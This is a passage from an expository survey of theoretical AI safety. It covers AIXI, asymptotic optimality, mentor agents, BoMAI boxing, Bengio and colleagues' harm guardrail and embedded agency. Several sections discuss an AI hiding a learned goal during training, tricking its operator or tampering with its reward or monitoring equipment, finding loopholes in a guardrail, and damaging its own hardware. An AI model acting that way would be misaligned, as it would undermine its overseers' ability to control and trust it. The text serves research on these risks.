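The way language models are trained gives a reason to expect some connection with Solomonoff's predictor. Developers train them to minimise log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the text that came next. If each training sequence comes from an environment ν drawn at random with probability w_ν, the predictor with the lowest possible average log loss is the Bayesian mixture with weights w_ν. If those weights were Solomonoff's, perfect training would produce Solomonoff's predictor. In 2024, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the output of random programs with limits on their length and running time. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) connected this approach to data compression, but left open what happens when training is imperfect or the true environment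 is not among the hypotheses.

*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) makes a stronger claim in its title. Sterkenburg objects that one could call any computable method an approximation in this sense by choosing a universal machine and limits under which the machine imitates only that method. The claim is meaningful only with a stated machine and a measured error.

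Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, report such a measurement. They tested 26 versions of language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters on sequences of digits from a known class of programs. They compared each model with a simple code that predicts each symbol from how often it has appeared so far. A mixture that gives this code a weight of 0.10 can fall at most log₂(1/0.10) = 3.32 bits behind it. Each bit behind means giving the sequence half as much probability. After 24 symbols, the best model was 4.5 bits behind and the median model was 36.5 bits behind, so the median model gave the sequence about 100 billion times less probability than the simple code did.

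Missing the 3.32-bit mark proves little by itself, because the weight of 0.10 is a choice and a universal mixture might give the code less. Over 256 symbols, the three models nearest the mark settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, as a mixture with a weight between about 0.008 and 0.0001 would. The other models kept falling further behind, which is stronger evidence against the claim because a mixture that gives the code any positive weight must eventually stop doing so. However, 256 symbols is a short test. The models also gave some probability to symbols that were not digits, which a predictor built for this task would not do. Zenil and colleagues consider some newer systems, including Fable and Astra, better but still limited candidates, because they regard these systems as more than purely statistical language models.

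Other results are mixed too. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, note that large pretrained models compress data very well, but do worse than standard compression programs once the model's own size is counted. They trained small models on text, images and audio, and found that these models did well at predicting the kinds of data they were trained on but, unlike large models, generally transferred weakly to other kinds. Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues in which neural networks with random parameters favoured functions that are simple as measured by a common compression algorithm. He considers the finding interesting but sees no good reason to treat this particular preference as a stand-in for Solomonoff's.

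*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) considers a predictor whose total KL divergence from the ideal mixture is at most η bits. The predictor's extra squared error, averaged over environments using the mixture's weights, is at most η·ln 2. But in a single environment of complexity K, its total error can be of the order of K + η·2^K.

Their construction shows how both can be true. The modified predictor gives 50% for each of the 1,000 predictions that follow an opening sequence with a probability of one in a million under the mixture. All its other predictions are unchanged. This adds at most 0.001 bits of divergence, so the average hardly changes. But in a deterministic environment that always begins with that opening, the predictor is useless for the next 1,000 steps. With η at 0.001 and a complexity K of only 50 bits, η·2^K is about a trillion.

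Li and Teng think this helps explain why models can score well on benchmarks and still fail in rare situations. Their theorem shows that such predictors exist, but not that training tends to produce them. If developers devote a fraction λ of the training data to a family of environments, the average extra error on that family is at most of the order of log(1/λ) + η/λ, however rare the family was before. This supports adding training data about rare but dangerous situations, though this only works for situations someone has thought of.

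### From prediction to action

AIXI extends the mixture to environments that respond to actions. Let h be the history so far, a an action, and e the percept that follows it, which includes a reward r. Each environment ν gives a probability for a series of percepts when the agent takes a given series of actions:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ).

The double bar separates the percepts, which the environment produces, from the actions, which the agent supplies. Dividing the probability of a longer series by that of a shorter one gives ξ(e | h, a), the probability of the next percept. With a discount factor β, the highest expected value after history h is

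V(h) = maxₐ Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) · [r + β·V(hae)],

where hae is the history after adding a and e. AIXI takes an action a that achieves this maximum. For each possible action it considers every percept that could follow, then its own best reply to each, and so on without end. The definition puts the agent outside the environment that it acts on, which causes problems of its own.

The guarantee that changing the machine changes prediction errors only by a constant does not carry over to AIXI. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows this by constructing priors (starting weights) that give every computable environment some weight but still make AIXI behave badly.

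Suppose the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer, and measure value as a share of the highest possible value. Choose a bad policy π that gets every third bit right and the others wrong, so that it earns 1/3 on average. Leike and Hutter's construction adds an environment ν that behaves exactly like the original mixture ξ while the agent follows π, but pays nothing for ever after the first departure from π. The new mixture is

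ξ′ = ½·ν + (ε/2)·ξ.

With ε = 0.01, ν has about 99% of the total weight, so if AIXI departs from π, it expects at most 0.01/1.01, or slightly under 1%, of the highest possible value. Following π is worth about 33%, so AIXI follows π. Nothing it sees will change this, because ν and ξ predict the same percepts as long as AIXI follows π. Leike and Hutter call ξ′ a dogmatic prior. Under this prior, AIXI follows π as long as the expected value of π under ξ stays above ε, even though random guessing would earn 1/2.

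If AIXI were forced to depart once and received any reward, that would refute ν, which assigns that outcome a probability of zero. But AIXI will not depart on its own. If it maximised only the next reward, the threat of later punishment would have no effect and it would predict well.

Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" universal machine, so dogmatic priors can't yet be excluded by requiring one. Leike and Hutter do agree that their machines are unnatural. Requiring short translation programs between machines doesn't solve this problem. With ε = 0.01, the bad machine needs only 7 extra bits to imitate the good one. The translation in the other direction can also be fairly short if π is simple, and someone still has to choose the machine to compare against.

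### Which optimality claims survive

Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. This includes, for example, a policy that always walks into a wall. At the first point where another policy chooses a different action, some computable environment gives a reward of 1 for ever after walking into the wall and 0 for ever after anything else. The other policy does worse in that environment, so it can't be at least as good in all of them.

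The Legg–Hutter intelligence score averages a policy's value over all environments with the universal weights, so it depends on the universal Turing machine used to define those weights. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same machine as the score, but it can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible if it uses a different one. The score's machine can also be chosen so that a policy of doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the highest possible.

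| Property | What it requires | Leike and Hutter's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality in the true environment | No policy earns more there | The agent would need to know the environment in advance |
| Pareto optimality | No rival is at least as good everywhere and better somewhere | Every policy has it |
| Highest Legg–Hutter score | The best weighted average over environments | AIXI has it only relative to a machine |
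| Strong asymptotic optimality | The gap to the best value goes to zero | No policy has it in every computable environment |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | The gap goes to zero on average over time | AIXI lacks it, but an agent with added exploration has it |

AIXI keeps a more limited guarantee. While it follows its own policy, its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value with probability 1. Under the dogmatic prior, for example, AIXI learns that π earns about 1/3. But the theorem doesn't cover actions that AIXI never takes, and AIXI never corrects its false estimate that guessing at random would be worth almost nothing.

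Results are better in some smaller classes of environments. Leike and Hutter mention ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the current state contains everything relevant to the future and the agent can always return to states it has left. In these environments, the Bayes-optimal policy approaches the best possible value if the agent looks further and further ahead as time passes. In general, AIXI explores too little to achieve this, and adding exploration could lead it into traps.

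### Where the goal comes from

Everything so far assumes that AIXI maximises reward, because its definition includes reward as the goal. Critics object that this leaves out inner alignment, the problem of making a trained system pursue the goal its developers intended. Training changes a neural network's parameters until it behaves well on the training tasks, but developers don't write a goal into the network, and several different goals might produce the same behaviour on those tasks.

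Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that people should not expect reward to become a trained system's goal by default. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. An agent trained to get pizza would meet this definition if it reliably preferred the reward signal without pizza to pizza without the signal.

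The update rule of REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm, shows why this need not happen:

change in θ = α · R · ∇log π_θ(a | h).

θ stands for the network's parameters, α is the step size, R is the reward, and the last term is the direction in which θ must change to make action a more likely after history h. R determines how strongly the training program reinforces an action. The rule does not require the network to represent R or to choose actions because of it. In AIXI's formula, by contrast, r is part of the quantity that the agent maximises. Turner's view is that reward shapes a system's behaviour, but this does not by itself make reward the system's goal.

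In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the world to plan with. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The two positions partly concern different systems. Reward is the target by design for systems, such as AIXI, that predict rewards and search for the actions that lead to the highest total.

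Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AIXI, replied to the inner-alignment objection in 2026 with two arguments. The first is that AIXI has a version of the same problem. Its reward comes from the environment, so it has to learn how the environment produces that reward. If a malign hypothesis about this process starts with too much weight, it could steer AIXI away from the actions that would correct the hypothesis, as the dogmatic prior does. To an observer, AIXI might then look much like a system that had learned the wrong goal.

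The two problems are similar, but they would need different remedies. Evidence about how the environment really produces reward would change AIXI's behaviour, because AIXI still maximises reward. The same evidence might not change the behaviour of a system that had learned a different goal, and such a system could even use the evidence to hide its goal during training. Wyeth warns that the distinction between goals and beliefs may be fragile.

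In his other argument, Wyeth predicts that developers will train systems on longer tasks, keep updating them after deployment, and perhaps show them their rewards directly. A system that tracks reward would then do well on every task, while one that pursues a substitute would fail whenever the substitute and the reward diverged. He also doubts that a network could generalise well enough to be dangerous while its goal generalised badly.

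This is a prediction about training, and no theorem about AIXI supports it. A substitute only has to match the reward in the situations that training covers, and a system can still be very capable in new situations while pursuing the substitute. Wyeth says his prediction could fail if rewards stop updating the system after deployment, if the system changes its goal after reflecting on its situation, or if it pursued a substitute from the start. If the prediction is right, theorems about reward maximisers will become more relevant to trained systems, but those systems would also have AIXI's incentive to take control of the process that produces their rewards.

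## Learning by exploration when mistakes cannot be undone

AIXI can fail because it explores too little to correct its false beliefs. One remedy is to require an agent to keep exploring until it does as well as it can. This works if the agent can recover from every mistake, but if some mistakes are permanent, the agent may eventually make one.

### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Multiplying a value by 1 − β turns the discounted sum into a weighted average of future rewards, so the highest possible value is 1, and standing on the maze's dispenser is worth 0.75 instead of 7.5. Let V*(hₜ) be the best value that any policy could achieve after the history hₜ, and let V^π(hₜ) be the value of the agent's own policy from there. In 2011, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter defined two versions of asymptotic optimality. An agent is strongly asymptotically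 optimal if, in every computable environment,

V*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ) → 0 with probability 1.

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap goes to zero only on average over time:

(1/t) · Σₖ₌₁ᵗ [V*(hₖ) − V^π(hₖ)] → 0 with probability 1.

To see the difference, suppose one lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 and another does so with probability 1/3. An agent that pulls the worse lever at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on pulls it only 1,000 times in its first million steps, and the average gap goes to zero. But the gap returns to the same size at every square number, so the agent doesn't meet the strong condition for this environment. An agent that pulls the worse lever with probability 1/t at step t does meet it, although it also pulls that lever infinitely often.

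Both definitions compare the agent with the best policy from its current position. Suppose one tile of the maze is a pit that the agent can never leave, where every reward is 0. Once the agent falls in, V* and V^π are both 0, so the gap is 0 and the agent counts as optimal. The pit is a trap, a situation from which the agent cannot return to better ones. A stricter standard, regret, compares the agent's total reward with what it could have earned from the start. In the pit, the agent's regret grows by about 0.75 at every step, even though the agent is asymptotically optimal.

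*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes three agents that satisfy one of the definitions of asymptotic optimality. The Thompson sampling agent draws an environment at random according to its current weights, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then draws again. The weight of the true environment never sinks to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and learning what happens under the best policy for it. BayesExp explores whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which it lowers over time. These two agents are weakly asymptotically optimal. Inq explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn, and is strongly asymptotically optimal under ordinary discounting.

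### Why such an agent must try everything

Suppose the maze contains a red button that the agent has pressed four times without any benefit. Consider a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the fifth press and then pays a reward of 1 for ever. The agent cannot tell the two environments apart unless it presses the button again. In the second one, pressing the button is worth 1, the highest possible value. An agent that has given up on the button earns less than that, and the difference does not shrink to zero. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal in the second environment, which is computable and so belongs to the class that the definition covers.

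The same argument applies after any number of presses. It also applies to any computable plan of fixed length, started from any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, so a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must carry out every such plan infinitely often. The agent is forced to explore because it can never rule out an imaginary heaven, whereas Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior stops AIXI from exploring by placing an imaginary hell after any departure from its policy.

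The proof assumes that the agent's value does not approach 1 in the true environment, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption. If an agent already receives nearly the highest reward at nearly every step, no imaginary environment can offer it much more, and it can stop exploring. The assumption still allows the highest reward to occur infinitely often, provided it does not fill most of the period the agent cares about. The conclusion holds for the three existing agents even without this assumption.

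This leads to the main theorem. Suppose a situation keeps recurring in which a particular plan would destroy the agent with probability at least 1%. The agent will try the plan again and again, and its chance of surviving every attempt is zero. In general, for any event that would show up in the agent's history if it happened, with probability 1 the event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, from some time on, no recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, the theorem covers only situations that recur in a positive fraction of all steps.

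Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if its own destruction has become inaccessible to it. They admit that the word does not fit a chess program, which could never destroy itself. But an autopilot that can no longer do anything fatal can hardly be flying a plane. The word is somewhat too strong as a general label, because destruction also becomes inaccessible if the operators fence off the only cliff, or if each new danger is less deadly than the last and the risk shrinks towards zero. The theorem also covers events other than the agent's destruction, such as the loss of the hospital's records.

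Most reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming ergodicity. An ergodic maze has no pits, so the most an agent can lose in an experiment is the time it needs to walk back. Cohen and colleagues compare this with the common assumption that noise follows a normal distribution. A method that assumes normal noise often does only slightly worse on real noise, but a method that assumes ergodicity may fail catastrophically in the real world because the assumption rules out catastrophes. More training or computing power would not make the assumption truer. Cohen and colleagues suggest that parents try to make it nearly true for their children by arranging a world in which a child can break an arm but not a neck.

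### Certain destruction, but no date

The Curiosity theorem is itself a limit result, and it has the same weakness as the reassuring ones. As an illustration, suppose an agent makes a fatal trial at step t with probability 0.01/t, if it is still alive. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, so the agent is certain to die eventually. Its probability of surviving n steps is

(1 − 0.01/1) · (1 − 0.01/2) · … · (1 − 0.01/n) ≈ 0.994 / n^0.01.

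The agent's chance of still being alive is about 87% after a million steps and about 10% after 10¹⁰⁰ steps. If it had taken a billion steps a second since the Big Bang, it would still have a better than even chance of being alive. The theorem applies equally to an agent that faces a 50% risk of death at every step and would almost certainly be dead within ten steps.

Exploring on such a schedule would not by itself guarantee asymptotic optimality in general environments. Suppose something valuable is available only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The expected number of times the agent would try it is 0.01 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 0.01, so it would most likely never discover it. Exploring more often doesn't solve the problem, since opportunities can be even rarer in another environment. The agents that satisfy the definition have to adjust their exploration to what they have learned, and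 nobody has derived how quickly that exploration would kill them.

So the theorem is a good argument against requiring asymptotic optimality in a dangerous world. It is hard to use it to predict what any particular system will do, because no one has shown that a trained system is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, and a system that isn't can stop exploring when the risk is no longer worth taking.

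AIXI can stop exploring too early. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that the step never comes. With a discount factor β of 0.9, trying action 1 at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the step never comes rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so a Bayesian agent sensibly gives up on action 1. It may be missing a reward of 1 at every later step, which is why AIXI is not asymptotically optimal.

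An agent needs sound estimates of risks to weigh them this way, but one that learns only from its own history has particular difficulty estimating fatal risks. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines death as the end of all percepts and shows that, for a value-maximising agent, this is equivalent to entering a trap where every reward is 0. As AIXI continues to survive, its estimate of the probability that it will die on its present course goes to zero, whatever the true probability.

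For example, suppose an agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses, one that its way of life is safe and one that it carries a 1% risk of death at each step. If the agent survives 1,000 steps, the weight of the dangerous hypothesis falls to about 0.00004. This would happen even if the dangerous hypothesis were true, because the one in 23,000 agents that survived that long would see the same evidence, and the dead ones could not update. AIXI's estimate of the risk of death can stay high for actions it has never taken, so, as Martin and colleagues put it, AIXI learns that it will live forever, "but not necessarily that it is immortal".

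### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Someone else could do the exploring. Cohen, Catt and Hutter answer their own theorem with an agent named Mentee, which never experiments by itself. At each step it either takes the action that its current beliefs favour or lets a mentor, who might be a person, choose. It is more likely to hand over when it expects to learn a lot from watching. In a simplified form,

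P(defer to the mentor) = min{1, η · G},

where G is the expected change in its beliefs about both the environment and the mentor's policy, measured by KL divergence, and η is a constant. With η = 0.1, Mentee would always defer when it expected to learn at least 10 bits.

Two theorems hold for Mentee with probability 1. The probability of deferring goes to zero, and Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor:

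lim inf [V^Mentee(hₜ) − V^mentor(hₜ)] ≥ 0.

Mentee's probability of deferring to the mentor tends to zero. Its prior has finite entropy, so it can gain only a finite amount of information, whereas it would gain an infinite amount if it kept deferring with more than some fixed probability. Once it has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, it accurately predicts what following the mentor would earn, and it would notice if its own policy earned less. The theorems assume that Mentee's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that discounting makes the distant future negligible.

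Cohen and colleagues tested a small approximation of Mentee in a version of Aslanides's maze. Reward dispensers stood at least five moves from the start, and each tile had a 20% chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where all the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and the mentor, while deferring to the mentor on about 6.7% of its steps. The other learners explored until they fell into traps. The test shows that a mentor's knowledge can replace dangerous experiments, but since this mentor knew about every trap, it does not show how Mentee would do with a mentor who misses some of the dangers.

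The theorem does not guarantee that Mentee avoids traps either, because both values in the formula are calculated from Mentee's own history. If Mentee walks into a pit while acting on its own beliefs, the guarantee still holds, since the mentor could do no better from inside the pit. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and that poor generalisation could still lead it to destruction when it isn't exploring.

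Other researchers have proved stronger results under stronger assumptions. According to Cohen and colleagues, Vanessa Kosoy studied an agent in a world with finitely many fully visible states, where the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action. Her agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take it there, and its total regret stays finite. In a more complicated world, an agent rarely meets exactly the same state twice, so this kind of rule would allow it almost no actions.

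### An agent confined to a room

A mentor protects the agent from ignorance, but a reward maximiser that understands its world well could try to seize control of its own rewards. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents BoMAI, or Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, an agent designed to lack this incentive in the limit.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and types in rewards. It maximises only the current episode's rewards. If anyone opens the door, the episode ends first, and the remaining rewards are 0. BoMAI could therefore affect the outside world only after the episode ends, so power there would not increase the reward it maximises. A human mentor chooses the actions during exploratory episodes, which become rare as BoMAI learns. BoMAI eventually earns at least as much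 reward as the mentor would.

This reasoning assumes that BoMAI has understood its situation correctly, which is hard to ensure. As long as nobody has tampered with the computer's memory, two hypotheses predict every reward perfectly. One is that reward is the number the operator types, and the other is that it is the number stored in a certain memory cell. But an agent that believes the second hypothesis has a reason to trick the operator into starting something outside that later changes the cell.

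Cohen and colleagues try to remove such hypotheses through the prior. They multiply each hypothesis's weight by q^ℓ, where q is below 1 and ℓ is the memory the hypothesis uses to simulate an episode. A harmless hypothesis can pause its simulation of the outside world while the door is shut and update it between episodes. A hypothesis in which outside events affect current rewards must simulate those events during the episode, which should take more memory. With q = 0.5, twenty extra memory cells reduce a hypothesis's weight by a factor of about a million.

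The theorem has two limits. For a given q, there is some probability that BoMAI will, from some episode onward, plan only with benign hypotheses, under which its actions cannot affect current rewards through the outside world. This probability goes to 1 as q goes to 0. The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate hypothesis that is not benign uses more memory than the truth. In support, Cohen and colleagues report that among the better-scoring programs on a public leaderboard of reinforcement-learning tasks, memory use increased with the size of the environment. This finding is only loosely related to the assumption, as they more or less concede by calling it a proof of concept.

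The limits also conflict. A very small q favours hypotheses too small to describe even the room, so BoMAI needs more evidence, and probably more episodes, before it predicts well. The theorem does not specify how many. In the conference version of the paper, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) argue informally that BoMAI would learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible, because mentors could deliberately demonstrate what happens when the door opens. But the later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), still offers only informal claims about the period before the limit, when BoMAI's operators would be in the room.

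### Can safety hold from the first step?

In the post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Cohen wrote that his result, which showed safety only in the limit, left something to be desired, "namely an agent which is safe for its entire lifetime". He thought lifetime safety would be very hard to prove for any agent, even one that correctly understood what counts as evidence about human values.

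One commenter replied that the title described a gap in the existing proofs more than a fact about value learning. With the right assumptions, the commenter expected a finite-time bound of the form

P(V*(h_T) − V^π(h_T) > ε) ≤ δ,

with stated numbers for the time T, the shortfall ε and the probability δ. The commenter thought this was probably possible in finite Markov decision processes and probably impossible in general environments. Even where it is possible, the formula still measures the shortfall from the agent's current position, so by itself it would not exclude traps.

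Another suggestion in the discussion was to assume a safe baseline policy, such as a human adviser's, that never strays too far from the best course, measured by the time it would take to get back. If recovery never takes more than 100 steps and β is 0.999, losing all reward during a recovery reduces the value by at most 9.5% of the highest possible value. Someone objected that getting back is usually impossible in the real world. The reply was that most actions that look reasonable have no important irreversible consequences.

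Both could be right, since a person can never return to exactly the same state of the world but seldom needs to. The assumption matters most for a system that acts in ways no adviser has tried, but it is also most doubtful there, because such a system will meet situations in which "looks reasonable" is no longer good evidence. A further comment under *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* suggests a more modest guarantee, that the agent does as well as possible according to the adviser's beliefs. Building such an agent would be the best available plan from the adviser's point of view, though the adviser's beliefs could still be wrong.

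Pessimism is another way to get safety before the limit. Researchers on safe exploration have long considered agents that maximise the lowest expected reward over all the models they still consider possible, or that take only actions from which they can probably return. In 2020, Cohen and Hutter combined such worst-case planning with a mentor in general environments. They proved that, with high probability, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will never cause a kind of event that has not already occurred in its history. Imitation is a simpler approach. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reply to six arguments that a very advanced system trained only to imitate humans would threaten humanity with extinction. A pure imitator leaves all exploration to people, but unlike Mentee it has no reason to surpass them.

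### Bounding harm through plausible hypotheses

A pessimistic agent builds caution into its own planning. Another approach is to leave the agent unchanged and check each action it proposes. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. The true probability depends on the true hypothesis about the world, which nobody knows. The aim is to find an upper bound on that probability using only hypotheses that remain plausible given the data.

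Suppose three hypotheses remain:

| Hypothesis | Current weight | Probability that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1% |
| B | 0.3 | 2% |
| C | 0.1 | 40% |

The weighted average is about 4.7%, so a guardrail that compared the average with a 10% threshold would allow the action. But if C is true, the real risk is 40%. Using the highest figure from any hypothesis would be safe whichever of the three is true, but with a large set of hypotheses, the guardrail would block almost every action because some far-fetched hypothesis would put the risk above the threshold. The guardrail therefore needs a rule for which hypotheses to keep considering.

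For independent data from a fixed source, Bengio and colleagues pick the hypothesis with the largest product of weight and harm probability (C in the table). They prove that, with probability 1, there is a time after which the harm probability under the chosen hypothesis is never below the true harm probability. With enough data, the true hypothesis gets a higher weight than any other. If the rule then picks a different hypothesis, that hypothesis has a larger product despite its smaller weight, so its harm probability must be higher than the true one. This is purely a limit result, and the guardrail cannot detect whether that time has come. The proof also assumes independent data, which an agent that learns and changes its behaviour does not produce.

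The general result drops independence and holds from the first step. Rank the hypotheses by weight and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those above it. In the table, α = 0.05 keeps all three and gives a bound of 40%, while α = 0.2 drops C and gives 2%. Let w be the prior weight of the true hypothesis. If α is smaller than δ·w, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

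true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the hypotheses kept,

at every step and for every action.

The proof uses the quantity 1/(current weight of the true hypothesis). If the true hypothesis generates the data, this quantity never rises on average, whatever the agent does. Such a positive quantity has at most a probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So the weight of the true hypothesis has at most a probability δ of ever falling below δ·w, where w is its starting weight. As long as it doesn't fall below that level, the agent keeps the true hypothesis among those it considers, which is enough even if the agent hasn't identified it as the true one.

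The guardrail can be too cautious. If the prior weight of the truth is 1% and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.0005. With Solomonoff's weights and a true environment that takes a million bits to describe, α would have to be below 2^(−1,000,000). The guardrail would then keep an enormous number of hypotheses, including simple ones like Leike and Hutter's imaginary hell, which no data could refute unless somebody tried a forbidden action. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem that some simple hypotheses may predict harm from harmless actions however much data there is. They suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating that such actions are safe.

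The same caution can also be useful. Suppose one hypothesis predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the operators' equipment records harm. No data can separate them while the equipment works, and BoMAI has the same difficulty with the memory cell. BoMAI plans with a single hypothesis and has to choose the right one, whereas the guardrail very probably keeps both if α is small enough. If tampering with the equipment counts as harmful under the first hypothesis, the guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper.

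### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a game with ten levers. Each lever has a known list of ten features that are either 0 or 1. A hidden list of ten 0s and 1s determines which features pay. There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, and each is a hypothesis with equal prior weight. The reward is the number of paying features the lever has, plus random noise with a variance of 1. If a reward exceeds a limit, the game explodes and the episode ends. The agent prefers levers with high expected rewards, which are also the most likely to exceed the limit. Each guardrail was tested over 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps.

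When α was close to 1, the general guardrail rarely blocked anything, and the agent often died. When α was close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the weighted average. The guardrail for independent data, whose assumptions the game violates, was about as cautious as the general one with a low α.

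These results support the theorem less than they may seem to. With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005, which is at the cautious end. Above about 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing. For larger α, the measured bound held more often than the theorem guarantees, but mainly on less dangerous actions. When the true probability of harm was 50%, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk.

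One of the guardrails used the true hypothesis, which a real guardrail wouldn't know. It allowed almost no deaths when its threshold was low enough, but many when the threshold was 10% per action. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% risk of death, has a 93% chance of dying, so even a perfect estimate of each action's risk doesn't limit the risk over a lifetime. To keep the total risk at 1%, the threshold would have to be about 0.04% for 25 actions and about one in 100 million for a million actions. An agent that runs forever would need a threshold that keeps falling.

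### If no hypothesis is true

Both theorems assume realisability. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a 2026 critique, argues that this makes the guarantee close to circular. To know that the bound applies, developers would have to verify that one of the system's hypotheses describes the world correctly in every respect relevant to harm. For a system that acts in many domains, that is about as hard as the safety problem itself. The essay adds that if the assumption fails, there is no approximately correct bound to fall back on.

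On the last point, Bengio and colleagues note that with independent data and no true hypothesis in the set, the weights can still concentrate on the hypotheses closest to the truth in KL divergence. But the closest hypothesis can be wrong about harm. To adapt one of their examples, suppose a fair coin decides whether an action is harmful, and the only two hypotheses put the probability of harm at 40% and 60%. Both are equally close to the truth. The balance of evidence between them moves at random, and infinitely often it favours 40% so strongly that the guardrail drops the 60% hypothesis. At those times, the bound is 40% and the true risk is 50%. So the essay is right about the harm bound, although a weaker result still holds for the weights.

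The charge of circularity is a little too strong. The inequality holds whenever some hypothesis that the guardrail keeps assigns the action at least its true probability of harm, even if that hypothesis is wrong about everything else. In a narrow domain, such as the game with ten levers, developers might be able to check this condition. But they have no theorem showing that a hypothesis that is cautious but not true will stay plausible as data accumulate, because the proof guarantees this only for the true hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues list bounds that need only partial explanations of the world as a task for further work.

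The essay's other objection concerns Scientist AI, the larger programme behind the paper. Scientist AI aims to build a predictor without goals of its own, but its researchers concede that the predictor could easily be given goals by adding scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and lets it act step by step. The essay concludes that preventing this is a matter of governance and that the harm bound is the more durable part of the programme.

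Even without scaffolding, a real guardrail would have to estimate the weights and harm probabilities with a neural network, since calculating them exactly is infeasible. Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that the agent proposing the actions has not learned to find loopholes in the estimate. Because the estimate is a proxy for the true risk, training the agent to get its actions past the guardrail also selects for actions whose danger the network underestimates.

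## Agents outside their world, with unlimited logic

The guardrail's harm bound requires a true hypothesis, which more computing power would not provide. Most theorems about AIXI also assume that the agent is outside its environment and that it knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Both assumptions remain false however large the computer is.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) examines all three assumptions by comparing two agents. Alexei, a dualistic agent like AIXI, plays a video game. He affects the game only through the controller and sees it only on the screen, he can hold every possible version of it in his head, and nothing in it can change his brain. Emmy, an embedded agent, is part of the world she acts on and reasons about. She is smaller than that world and made of the same material, her decisions are events in it, and it can change her.

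Demski and Garrabrant object that Emmy has problems that Alexei doesn't have at all, so an approximate solution to his problems may not be even a rough solution to hers. They don't object that nobody can run AIXI, since a theorist may study an impossible program to understand possible ones.

### An agent that can damage its own hardware

AI safety theorists often discuss a robot that drops an anvil on the computer that runs it. The robot does this because its model of the world doesn't connect that computer with its own decisions. An example with milder damage shows the mechanism better. Suppose a robot has ten buttons and knows which one gives a reward of 1 each time it is pressed. The others give nothing. The robot can press one button per step, or it can spend a step pulling the memory chips out of its own computer and trading them for a single reward of 3. Without the chips, the computer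 chooses buttons at random and gets an average reward of 0.1 per step.

With a discount factor β of 0.9, pressing the right button for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the robot plans with AIXI's formula and treats the chips as just another object, it values the trade at

3 + 0.9 · 10 = 12,

so it pulls them out. The true value is

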